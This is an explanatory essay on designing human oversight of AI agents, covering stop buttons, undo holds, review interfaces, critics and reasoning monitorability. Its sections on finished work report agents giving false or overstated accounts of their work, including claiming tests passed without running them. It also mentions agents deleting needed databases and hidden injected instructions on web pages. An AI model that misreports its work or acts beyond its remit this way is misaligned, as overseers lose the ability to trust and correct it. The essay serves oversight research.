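The average also gives the supervisors too much credit. In an earlier phase of the study, without supervision, Operator had avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and had stopped to ask the user in the other five. The supervisor's judgement mattered most in those five:

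| Manipulation | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected settings | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Relevant details made to look irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

People avoided these five manipulations 54% of the time on average when supervising, compared with 33% when working alone. Each figure comes from only about 11 people. Participants often succeeded by skipping the task as soon as Operator did something unexpected, without identifying the manipulation. Skipping had no consequences for them in the study, but someone who needs a plane ticket can't skip every doubtful booking.

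Watching also narrowed people's attention to whatever the agent had chosen. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised and 59% of the tasks they did themselves. One participant said of the products Operator had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the web page, and they often missed actions as they did so. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice. Tang and colleagues recommend marking the agent's reasons and actions on the web page itself, so that people have only one place to look.

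Operator is now an old system, but other studies suggest that other agents have the same problem. *How Dark Patterns Manipulate Web Agents* found that dark patterns steered agents to the harmful outcome in over 70% of 700 tasks, compared with 31% for people. The patterns worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned for longer. *The Obvious Invisible Threat* tested 39 people and six agents on pages with malicious instructions hidden in the content, and found that many of the attacks also worked on people, so a person supervising an agent may not catch them.

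### A stop button that works

An overseer who notices a problem must also be able to act on it, and Summer Yue couldn't do so from her phone. Designers should treat stopping a run as an engineering problem with three requirements.

The engineer must be able to stop the run from any device on which she can follow it. If her phone shows the agent deleting databases, the same screen should let her stop it. The stop request should go to the server that runs the agent, so it still works when her laptop is closed.

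Stopping a run also must not depend on the model. If she types "stop" into the chat, the agent may not read the message until its current command finishes, and may take the message to mean "stop deleting test-search" and move on to test-login. A stop button should act on the software that passes the agent's commands to the cloud provider. That software can refuse all new commands and withdraw the agent's credential, whatever the model tries next. It also has to stop any helper agents and cancel any scheduled jobs the agent created, because these can continue after the main agent stops.

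Finally, the run has to end in a state that the engineer can understand. The provider may already be carrying out a command when she presses the button, and cutting the connection won't call it back. It only means that the reply never arrives. The software should ask the provider what happened and meanwhile show her something like this:

> Stopped at 14:32. Deleted: test-search. Uncertain: test-login (command sent, checking the result). Not started: test-billing.

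Stopping between two related changes can also cause trouble. If the agent has removed the test-login database from the shared inventory but not yet deleted it, other teams will think it is gone while it is still running. A separate pause button could let the agent finish both changes before it waits. The stop button should act at once and list anything left half done.

A designer can test the stop button by pressing it from a locked phone, with the laptop offline and the model in the middle of a command, and timing how long it takes for the last action to run. But a deletion may take two seconds, and the engineer may need five to read the status line and react. Even a perfect stop button won't save the database in that case, so she also needs undo.

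### What undo can bring back

Both Raskins preferred undo to warnings. In *A List Apart*, Aza Raskin used Gmail as his model because it offered an undo link after each deletion and also kept the message in the trash for anyone who noticed a mistake later. Platt argued in *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* that, with good undo, emptying the recycle bin is the only operation in a whole system that destroys anything. He wanted the bin to empty itself after a set time, so that people would rarely have to empty it themselves.

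An agent's software can make actions recoverable in several ways, each with a weakness.

| Technique | How it works | In the clean-up | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Save a copy before the agent changes anything | Copy the shared inventory | Restoring the whole copy also erases colleagues' later edits |
| Delayed commit | Collect changes and apply them later | Hold the inventory corrections for an hour | Other teams see the old entries until then |
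| Soft deletion | Hide an item but keep its data for a set time | Keep deleted databases for 100 days | The firm goes on paying for storage |
| Compensating action | Take a new action that repairs some of the harm | Tell other teams about a wrong inventory entry | It can't reverse what they did in the meantime |

Jef Raskin wanted a single undo that worked the same way throughout the computer. Salon's writer, a programmer, explained that this is hard to build because the software has to record every change that affects the user's data. Microsoft Word's undo, for example, restored the document after a "cut" but left the clipboard changed. An agent's undo can be incomplete in the same way. If it restores the data in test-billing but not finance's permission to read it, the quarterly report will still fail.

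People also have to know what to undo. Aza Raskin sometimes deleted the wrong event from Google Calendar, which had no undo, and then couldn't tell what he had lost. Salon describes a user of the accounting program Quicken who accidentally changed the year of a payment from 1999 to 1909 and spent several hours finding out why it had disappeared. The engineer is in a worse position than either, because she didn't make the agent's changes herself. She needs a list of those changes, with a button to undo each one and another to undo the whole run.

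One reader of A List Apart argued that people almost always notice within a second or two that they have destroyed their own work, so it is enough to let them undo their last action. An agent's mistakes can go unnoticed for much longer. The test-billing database is read quarterly, so its deletion could go unnoticed until the next read. If the agent deletes it on 3 March, a 30-day hold would end three days too early, while a 100-day hold would run until 11 June. Even if the agent had deleted the database immediately after a quarterly read, a 100-day hold would leave nine days to spare.

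During the hold, the database must look deleted to anyone who tries to read it, or nobody will discover the problem. The error message could read, "The clean-up agent deleted this database on 3 March. You can restore it until 11 June." The software should also record every failed attempt to read it. By day 100, the engineer would have a quarter's record of whether anyone had tried to use the database, which nobody had on 3 March. The agent's credential must not allow it to empty the bin or shorten the hold. Like the plan's 120-day limit, the hold is too short to catch a database that is used only once a year, and the law may require some personal data to be deleted sooner.

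With such a hold in place, the engineer's approval matters less. A wrong deletion might then cost $200 in delay and restoration work instead of $10,000. If 5% of deletions are wrong and an overseer catches 17% of the wrong ones, each prompt prevents $1.70 of expected loss, only $0.70 more than the $1 it costs.

The Raskins' argument doesn't extend to actions whose effects leave the system. Once someone has read an email, its sender can only write a correction. A program can hold outgoing mail for a few minutes, but another A List Apart reader objected that any delay would annoy people who use email for urgent business. If an agent leaks a password, the firm can change the password so that the leaked one no longer works, but it has no such remedy for a leaked list of its customers' illnesses. For actions like these, protection has to come beforehand, from a limit, an automatic check or a person.

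### Several agents at once

The engineer may be following more than one run. In 2004, two researchers at Brigham Young University, Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed an estimate of how many robots one person can control:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot does useful work after an instruction, and interaction time is how long a person spends on it before it can continue. If an agent works for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of an engineer's attention, she can keep 12 ÷ 3 = 4 agents working. If reviewing each agent's work takes her 6 minutes, she can keep only 2 working.

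Olsen and Wood tested the equation in races with cash prizes, in which people steered up to 18 simulated robots through mazes. The cleverest robots worked about three times as long per instruction as the simplest, and people kept about three and a half times as many of them busy (5.1 compared with 1.5). When a smaller display forced people to scroll, they kept only 4.0 of the cleverest robots busy.

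Interaction time includes deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing and working out a solution, as well as giving instructions. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, so the simple division is likely to be too optimistic for large numbers. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found evidence in simulations that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum capacity. That seems likely for people overseeing agents as well, because two agents can need help at once, and an engineer who already has as many as she can handle then falls behind.

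A more basic flaw for oversight is that the equation doesn't account for the quality of the agent's work or the engineer's review. In the mazes, activity meant progress because a moving robot was always getting closer to its goal, but an agent can be active while deleting the wrong database. If the engineer skims each result in 3 minutes when a proper review would take 6, her calculated capacity doubles, although she will probably catch fewer errors.

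Most people seem to run few agents at a time. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* found that, over 30 days, 84% of Claude Code users never had more than two sessions active at once, while 11.4% peaked at three and 4.7% at four or more. In a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals for Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot. Among 14 developers with long experience of parallel sessions interviewed for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), however, three at once was the most common number. One of them could no longer remember what they had asked the first agent to do by the time it needed attention again.

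These developers looked at a session when the agent finished, asked a question, reported an error or took unexpectedly long. They most often missed the questions and errors, which needed the fastest response. Several found that an agent had been waiting for an answer to a question they hadn't seen.

A shared queue would put all such requests in one place, and the designer then has to choose their order. Any run that may be doing harm should come first, such as one in which an agent has changed more inventory entries than its plan allowed. The software should pause that run without waiting for the engineer, so that a slow response only delays the work.

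For the rest, a sensible rule is to divide the cost of each minute's delay by the number of minutes the answer takes, and to start with the highest result. Suppose one agent has a question that takes one minute to answer, and each minute of delay costs $5. Another needs approval to delete test-billing, which takes five minutes to check, and each minute of delay costs $1. Answering the question first costs $5 for the first agent's delay and $6 for the second's, a total of $11, while the opposite order costs $35.

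Under the rule, quick questions keep arriving and pushing the careful decision back. Test-billing is safe while it waits, but the engineer shouldn't have to decide whether to delete it in the half-minute between two other requests. The queue could keep permanent actions in a separate list for her to go through in one sitting. It should also calculate urgency from deadlines and blocked work, and ignore an agent's claim that something is urgent, since planted instructions could include such a claim. Each entry should repeat the run's goal and show what has changed since she last looked, so that she can resume the review more quickly.

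Long and colleagues built a dashboard along some of these lines. It shows each agent as a card that turns yellow and blinks when the agent needs an answer, and it includes a planning tool that keeps agents from editing the same files. Sixteen developers each spent up to 20 minutes on a set of six small programming tasks with these tools and up to 20 minutes on another set without them. With the tools, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran 3.3 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.3 without. Their rating of how well they noticed that an agent had finished or needed them rose from 3.6 to 6.2 out of 7.

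Participants' sense of control over the agents barely changed (4.3 compared with 3.9, not a statistically significant difference), and neither did their rating of how well their interventions redirected an agent. The tasks didn't require them to review the agents' code. If each result had needed careful review, the interaction time would have gone up, and they could have kept fewer agents busy.

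## Reviewing finished work

Someone who runs three agents at once often looks closely at a run only after it has ended. Suppose the engineer approved all three deletions on 3 March, and the agent then sent her this message:

> Done. I deleted three unused test databases, added five missing owner labels and corrected two inventory entries. No production systems were affected.

Every number in the message is right, but the word "unused" is wrong, because the finance team will want test-billing again on 5 April. The 100-day hold means she can still restore the database, but only if she notices one wrong word in a message that reads well, or one wrong step among 60.

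### Errors that people miss in a trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people find errors in an agent's work, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The first used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype with editable plans, which lists its steps and shows screenshots and summaries. Participants had it run three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna appetizer recipes from a website, and working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes if it visited four times a year.

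Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, in one line of a long trace. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. A $5 error in the estimate for the five-year-old's ticket would make the cost of four visits wrong by $20.

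Several participants looked mainly at the final answer and went back to the trace only if something seemed unlikely. They could catch an absurd total this way, but would miss a wrong total that looked plausible. The participant with the wrong pizza order read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. Another noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official site, but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

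People also disagreed about what counted as correct for some results. Aquarium tickets cost different amounts on different days, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. A reviewer can't settle this unless the result shows which price the agent used.

### Reviewing the process or the outcome

The participants had complained that the trace was long and repetitive, so the second study tried three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A short text explained the answer, with citations that opened screenshots. The third summary listed the requirements the answer had to meet, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made.

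The flowchart encourages the reviewer to check whether the agent went about the task sensibly (process-based review), while the list of requirements encourages her to check whether the result is what she wanted (outcome-based review).

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
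| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The first column corresponds to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the flowchart may have had the harder errors. The ranking is therefore only suggestive.

People who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the process looked reasonable, for example that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But a flowchart box labelled "Look up youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. The planning experiment by He and colleagues showed that even a sound plan can end in a wrong result.

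In outcome-based review, people lose track of how the agent reached its result. One participant found the context "very torn apart" in the list of requirements, and participants went back to the full trace eight times with that design, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Reviewers may need to see the process to catch a mistake. In the fruit-fly analysis that Passi and Singh observed, the output was within tolerance and the error was visible only in the procedure. A reviewer should be able to go straight from a requirement to the relevant part of the run.

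### Faster and more confident, but no better at catching errors

The third study tested an interface built on that idea. The interface placed requirements and assumptions below the trace and linked each one to the relevant text and screenshots. A requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, and a red cross if something contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

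People judged answers correctly 37 times out of 48 (77%) with the new interface and 35 times (73%) with the old one. The published averages imply that this small gain came entirely from people accepting more of the right answers, all 24 with the new interface instead of 22. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with each interface.

When people caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, up from 3.6 with the old one.

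The researchers expressed these differences as Hedges' g, which makes it possible to compare effects measured in different units:

g = correction × (new average − old average) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average. The correction factor is slightly below 1 because small samples tend to exaggerate effects. For the time taken to catch an error, the difference was −41 seconds and the standard deviation was about 62 seconds. Dividing the first by the second gives an effect size of −0.67, or −0.65 after correction. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers had an effect size of 0.85.

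Both figures describe only part of the data. Across all answers, the new interface saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29). The 95% confidence interval for how quickly people caught errors runs from about −1.5 to 0.1, so the true effect could be very large or absent. For false confidence, the interval runs from about 0 to 1.9. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the verdicts as independent although each participant gave several.

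Samples this small can't show that the new interface was useless, either. With 13 of 24 errors caught in each condition, the data are compatible with a true difference of nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The study is better evidence that reviewers' speed and confidence are poor measures of the share of errors they catch.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with a different design. It gave 14 people live versions of the web pages behind an agent's answer, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one task, the agent had looked for the cheapest flat in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and the reviewer could see the wrong location in the search box and change it there.

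The live pages cut the average time to a correct answer from 168 seconds with source links to 130. Confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, people submitted the right one in 19 of 28 cases (68%) with live pages, compared with 17 of 28 (61%) with source links. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly.

### Check marks based on the agent's own account

In the third Microsoft study, the researchers created the check marks by hand from the agent's trace, so the interface showed a green check mark even if the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement. A product that generated check marks from its agent's trace would make the same mistake.

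The reviewer then sees an answer, a trace and a check mark that all agree, and may take them for three pieces of evidence when they come from one source. One participant said the check mark made the system seem "100% confident". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that wrong check marks contributed to the false confidence. They didn't test the interface without check marks, so the highlights or the tidier layout could also have been responsible.

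Agents' reports on their own work contain errors often enough to matter. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He et al., 2026) examined 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. A report can misstate a detail of successful work, so this figure is not a task failure rate. But in a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved.

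In one of those cases, an agent combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded it to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user asked for was still missing. The tests checked the code but not where it was uploaded.

Users can't count on agents to correct their own inaccurate reports unprompted. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found inaccurate self-reporting in 23% of 16,118 episodes in which developers objected to something an agent did. Across all kinds of complaint, the agent corrected itself in only 3% of the episodes with a visible resolution. The study could not count false reports that nobody noticed.

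Reports also leave out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed sessions in which agents typically took 59 actions and made four claims about them. On average, a report referred to 9% of the actions. Reports should be brief, so leaving out actions isn't a fault in itself. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the run. The measure is coarse, because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing files. Still, a reviewer who checks the report against the plan may be reassured by a match in the very runs where the agent did something else.

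Having a second model fill in the check marks doesn't automatically solve this. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge 99 claims against the logs, it accepted 67% of them, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%.

### Reading the model's reasoning

Some interfaces also let the reviewer open the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. This reasoning can be easy to read and still omit steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore gives it two scores, one for whether a person can follow it and one for whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Reasoning that is readable and complete may still not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what actually produced the answer.

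Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a model's reasoning text influenced later parts. They had two models solve simple school maths problems, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the removed sentence. Eighty people then each tried 50 times to pick the influential sentence from four candidates.

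Readers were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Agreement among them didn't help much, since even the most popular choices were right on only about 40% of the questions. In one example, the model's sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters" depended on "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," not on the earlier sentence that gave the distance.

The test is hard because readers must detect influences that reviewers can usually ignore. Removing a filler sentence may change what the model writes next without changing its final answer, and a reader who misses that influence might still spot an arithmetic mistake. But the result shows that people can't reliably reconstruct how a model reached its answer by reading its reasoning as they would read a colleague's.

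Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked at the verdicts themselves in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed groups of 25 high-school graduates answers to difficult science and maths problems, with different kinds of explanation. Half of the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 54% |
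| The model's reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their results are slightly more favourable to reasoning than that, because people who saw it accepted more right answers and were no better or worse at catching wrong ones. People caught the most errors when they saw arguments on both sides, but each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so the seven-point drop in wrong answers accepted could be chance.

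In earlier research, models' answers didn't always follow from their written reasoning, and correct reasoning was only loosely connected with correct answers. The engineer can still look for leads in the reasoning, such as the definition of "unused" that the agent applied, but she has to check them elsewhere.

### A layout for the review

The review screen should begin with the result, because the engineer has to accept or reject it. This carries a risk, because *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with a model's answer trusted it more and detected fewer flaws in its reasoning. The interface can reduce this risk by stating what changed without the agent's verdict on it. For example, "Deleted test-search, test-login and test-billing" gives her three names to think about, while "Deleted three unused databases" encourages her to accept the agent's judgment that they were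 unused.

Next come her requirements, each with a status and the source of that status. For the clean-up, the top of the screen could read:

> Deleted test-search, test-login and test-billing. Added five labels and changed two inventory entries. You can restore all three databases until 11 June.

| Requirement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Delete only databases in the test account | Confirmed | The cloud provider's lists before and after the run |
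| Delete only unused databases | **Contradicted for test-billing** | Access log: finance-report read it four times in the past year |
| Correct the shared inventory | Claimed by the agent, not checked | Both entries, before and after |

The third status is an addition to the Microsoft design. Without it, a claim that nobody has checked would get either an unwarranted green check mark or a question mark that hides what the agent reported.

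The assumptions come next, starting with the most consequential. The software can estimate an assumption's effect by changing it and checking which results change. The 30-day limit belongs at the top because a deletion depended on it. The assumption that whoever created a database also owns it affects only five labels, which the engineer can edit at any time. Participants in the third study wanted to change assumptions they disagreed with, so the limit should be editable here too, with a button to restore whatever the new limit would have kept.

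As it should before the deletions, the screen should also distinguish what the agent looked for and didn't find from what it never searched. One participant in the second study preferred the list of requirements for this reason, saying that the other summaries had conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

Each line should link to the raw evidence, such as the log entries, rather than to the agent's description of it. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that lets a reviewer trace a claim back to the actions, files and checks behind it. Selecting the relevant evidence saves a lot of reading. In the 96 web tasks that Zhang and colleagues analysed, agents visited an average of 5.2 pages per task, of which only 2.2 mattered for checking the answer. Their software missed 14% of the pages that mattered, so the full trace should stay one click away.

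An empty list of evidence is also useful. One agent, asked which wheelchair-accessible bar was closest to a museum, answered from "domain knowledge" without consulting any pages. A reviewer who sees "0 pages" beside the answer knows she has to look it up.

### Checks that can disagree with the agent

A green check mark should mean that something other than the agent's account supports the claim. An ordinary program can compare the provider's lists of databases before and after the run, and its result doesn't depend on what the agent wrote. The reviewer could open the official price page to check the aquarium passes, and could check whether the misdirected upload appears where she asked for it.

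A check that uses a separate source can still miss the agent's error if it repeats the agent's assumption, for example by searching only the last 30 days of the access log. Before adding a check, a designer should ask what it would show if the agent were wrong.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action. In one session they examined, the agent reported "All tests pass" without having run any tests. In the clean-up, "No production systems were affected" is a claim of this kind. If the agent's credential worked only in the test account, the interface can cite that limit as evidence that the agent didn't change production directly. But production programs that read the deleted databases could still be affected, so the interface should list those programs separately.

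Checks take time, and participants in the third study already spent nearly four minutes on each answer. Many of them redid the task in a browser, which few people would do every day for work they had delegated. The engineer could look at one or two of the five labels and leave the rest, since mistakes there are easy to fix. She should check all three deletions and ask finance about test-billing.

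## Using AI to help the overseer, and keeping the overseer skilled

A second AI system could help an engineer who has to check three deletions and question the finance team. It could look for faults in the agent's work, summarize the run, fetch evidence or choose what she needs to look at.

Douglas Engelbart set out the idea behind such help in a 1962 report, *Augmenting Human Intellect*. He wanted computers to make people better at approaching, understanding and solving complex problems. He treated the person, the tools, the methods and the person's training as one system, and asked what the whole system could do. This suggests testing an oversight interface by whether the engineer and her tools together catch more errors than either would alone.

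Suppose an overseer catches 50 of every 100 errors and an AI checker catches 60. If their misses are independent and she acts on everything either flags, together they catch 80. If she always adopts the checker's verdict, they catch 60 and her work adds nothing, and if she always overrules it, they catch 50. Acting on every flag also increases false alarms. If each independently rejects 10% of correct results, together they reject 19%.

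### People and AI together

Human-AI combinations usually fail this test. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g.

| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
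| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone did better than AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, for tasks that required a decision | −0.27 |
| The same, for tasks that required creating something | +0.19 (not statistically significant) |

The first row shows that AI help improved people's work, but it doesn't show that people with AI help did better than the AI would have done alone.

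One research group tested people on two tasks, using the same interface and an AI system that was 73% accurate on both. People identified 81% of birds correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI's advice.

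In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is also how an approval prompt works. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people working with AI again did better on average than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, and the studies varied too much to predict a particular interface's performance from either average.

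People can also trust an AI system too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists did no better on average when they saw predictions from a system that outperformed two-thirds of them. They often overrode its high-confidence predictions.

They may have lacked practice at telling its good advice from its bad. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. When people got both explanations and this feedback, human–AI combinations tended to beat the better of the human or the AI alone (+0.30). With explanations but no feedback, the combinations did worse (−0.31). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so other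 differences between the studies could explain the gap.

Overseers of agents rarely get such feedback. The engineer who approved deleting test-billing might never hear that a colleague had to restore it. The software has a record of the restoration and of who approved the deletion, so it could notify her.

### Critics and summaries

A critic is a model that points to possible faults in another model's work. The person then has to judge whether those faults are real, rather than search for them. OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model trained to find bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, was an early example. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reported that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it didn't outperform CriticGPT alone. A critic that reports more faults also tends to invent more. OpenAI found that teams of people and CriticGPT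 reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

Today's AI critics are far stronger than earlier ones, but an engineer still has to sort real faults from invented ones. This is easier if each criticism includes something she can check, such as an entry in the access log.

A summary saves the overseer time, but she judges only a selection from the record and can't see what was left out. In the small study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people recognized between 39% and 65% of wrong answers, depending on the kind of summary. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a summary of the model's reasoning hardly changed how many wrong answers people accepted. The source of a summary also matters. A second model that summarizes the agent's report will repeat the word "unused", while one that works from the access log could contradict it.

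### Showing evidence or a verdict

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared several kinds of AI help with fact-checking. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A fact-checking model had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. For sentences on which this model had low confidence, different groups saw different parts of its output.

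People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the verdict did best when the model was right, answering 86% correctly. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations improved from 71% to 79% when the model was right. When it was wrong, they scored 64%, compared with 62% without help, a difference that could easily be chance. Only this kind of help improved accuracy overall.

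A quotation can still be useful when the model has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, but a wrong verdict can only mislead. An assistant for the engineer should therefore show her who reads test-billing and leave out "safe to delete". In the approval-prompt experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the prompts that helped people most also gave the facts without a verdict.

In a later round, once the same pool of raters had become better at the task, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference. Showing them the full output, including the verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than giving them no help. A designer who tests an aid only on beginners could therefore hinder experienced overseers.

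### Letting a model choose what people see

A second model can also settle the easy cases and send the rest to a person. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model up to 50 times on each sentence and used the level of agreement among the runs as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, they replaced the model's verdict with the human majority verdict.

| Who judged the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy |
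|---|---|
| People alone, individually | 75.1% |
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| The model alone | 87.7% |
| The model, with people judging the 280 doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the evidence | 91.3% |

This arrangement passes Engelbart's test, and people had to judge only 15% of the sentences. It worked because people judged the doubtful sentences better than the model did (71% against 61%), and because the model's confidence identified those sentences fairly well. For the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested, confidence estimates barely distinguished successes from failures, so a filter that relied on them would send people an almost random selection of the agents' work.

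Even this good filter missed more than half of the model's errors. The accuracy figures imply that the model got 236 sentences wrong and was confident about roughly 125 of them, so no person reviewed those. The engineer should therefore also see a random sample of what the filter passed. If she sees only doubtful cases, she may also forget what an ordinary run looks like.

### Help before or after the person's own judgement

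Some decisions have no right answer to check them against, such as whether a database counts as unused after 30 days or after a year. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) presents an experiment on such decisions. The full report is *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin.

Fifty professional analysts used Claude Code to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices between defensible methods, such as measuring yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. For each choice, a coin flip that the analysts didn't know about determined which option the agent would favour. The agent made the best honest case for that option.

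Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had ignored it. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in their explanations, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Overseers' own reports are therefore a poor measure of how much they rely on an agent.

Both options were defensible, so the analysts weren't missing errors. The agent may even have prevented some. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that 55% of analyses had serious flaws without AI, compared with 6% with it. But if many teams use the same model, its preferences can look like agreement among independent experts. Cornelißen's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs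 when it had no instructions to favour an option.

Timing probably contributed, since Cornelißen reports that in 77% of the decisions the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. Analysts who had already taken a position still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, so having a view first protected them only partly. The experiment had only one task, and the analysts were new to farming, so people who know their subject may be less easily swayed.

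Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask for the person's view first, or give the best argument for each option. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports the first suggestion, although simply making people wait worked about as well. The second suggestion has less support. When Jain and colleagues showed raters opposing arguments, the raters' accuracy didn't improve.

For the clean-up, the interface could show the engineer the question, "How long must a database go unread before you would delete it?" If she answers "a year", it shows her that the agent's limit is 30 days and that the two limits lead to different decisions on only one database, test-billing. She has to resolve that difference herself.

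### The ironies of automation

These aids work only if the overseer knows enough to use them. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the ironies of automation. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people lose skills they don't use, and better automation gives them less practice. Taking over also requires more skill than routine work, because people have to do it when something unusual has happened.

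Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi apply this argument to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. An overseer needs expertise in the task, awareness of the current situation and the habit of questioning what she reads. People keep these abilities by doing the work, but the agent now does it, so Mitchell and her coauthors conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth reports that hide problems. This is plausible, but they don't report a case of it happening.

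Anthropic ran a randomized trial with 52 software engineers who had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. PPC Land reports that those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code by hand. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), engineers who used the AI for conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, and those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so the difference between those two groups may partly reflect differences between the engineers themselves.

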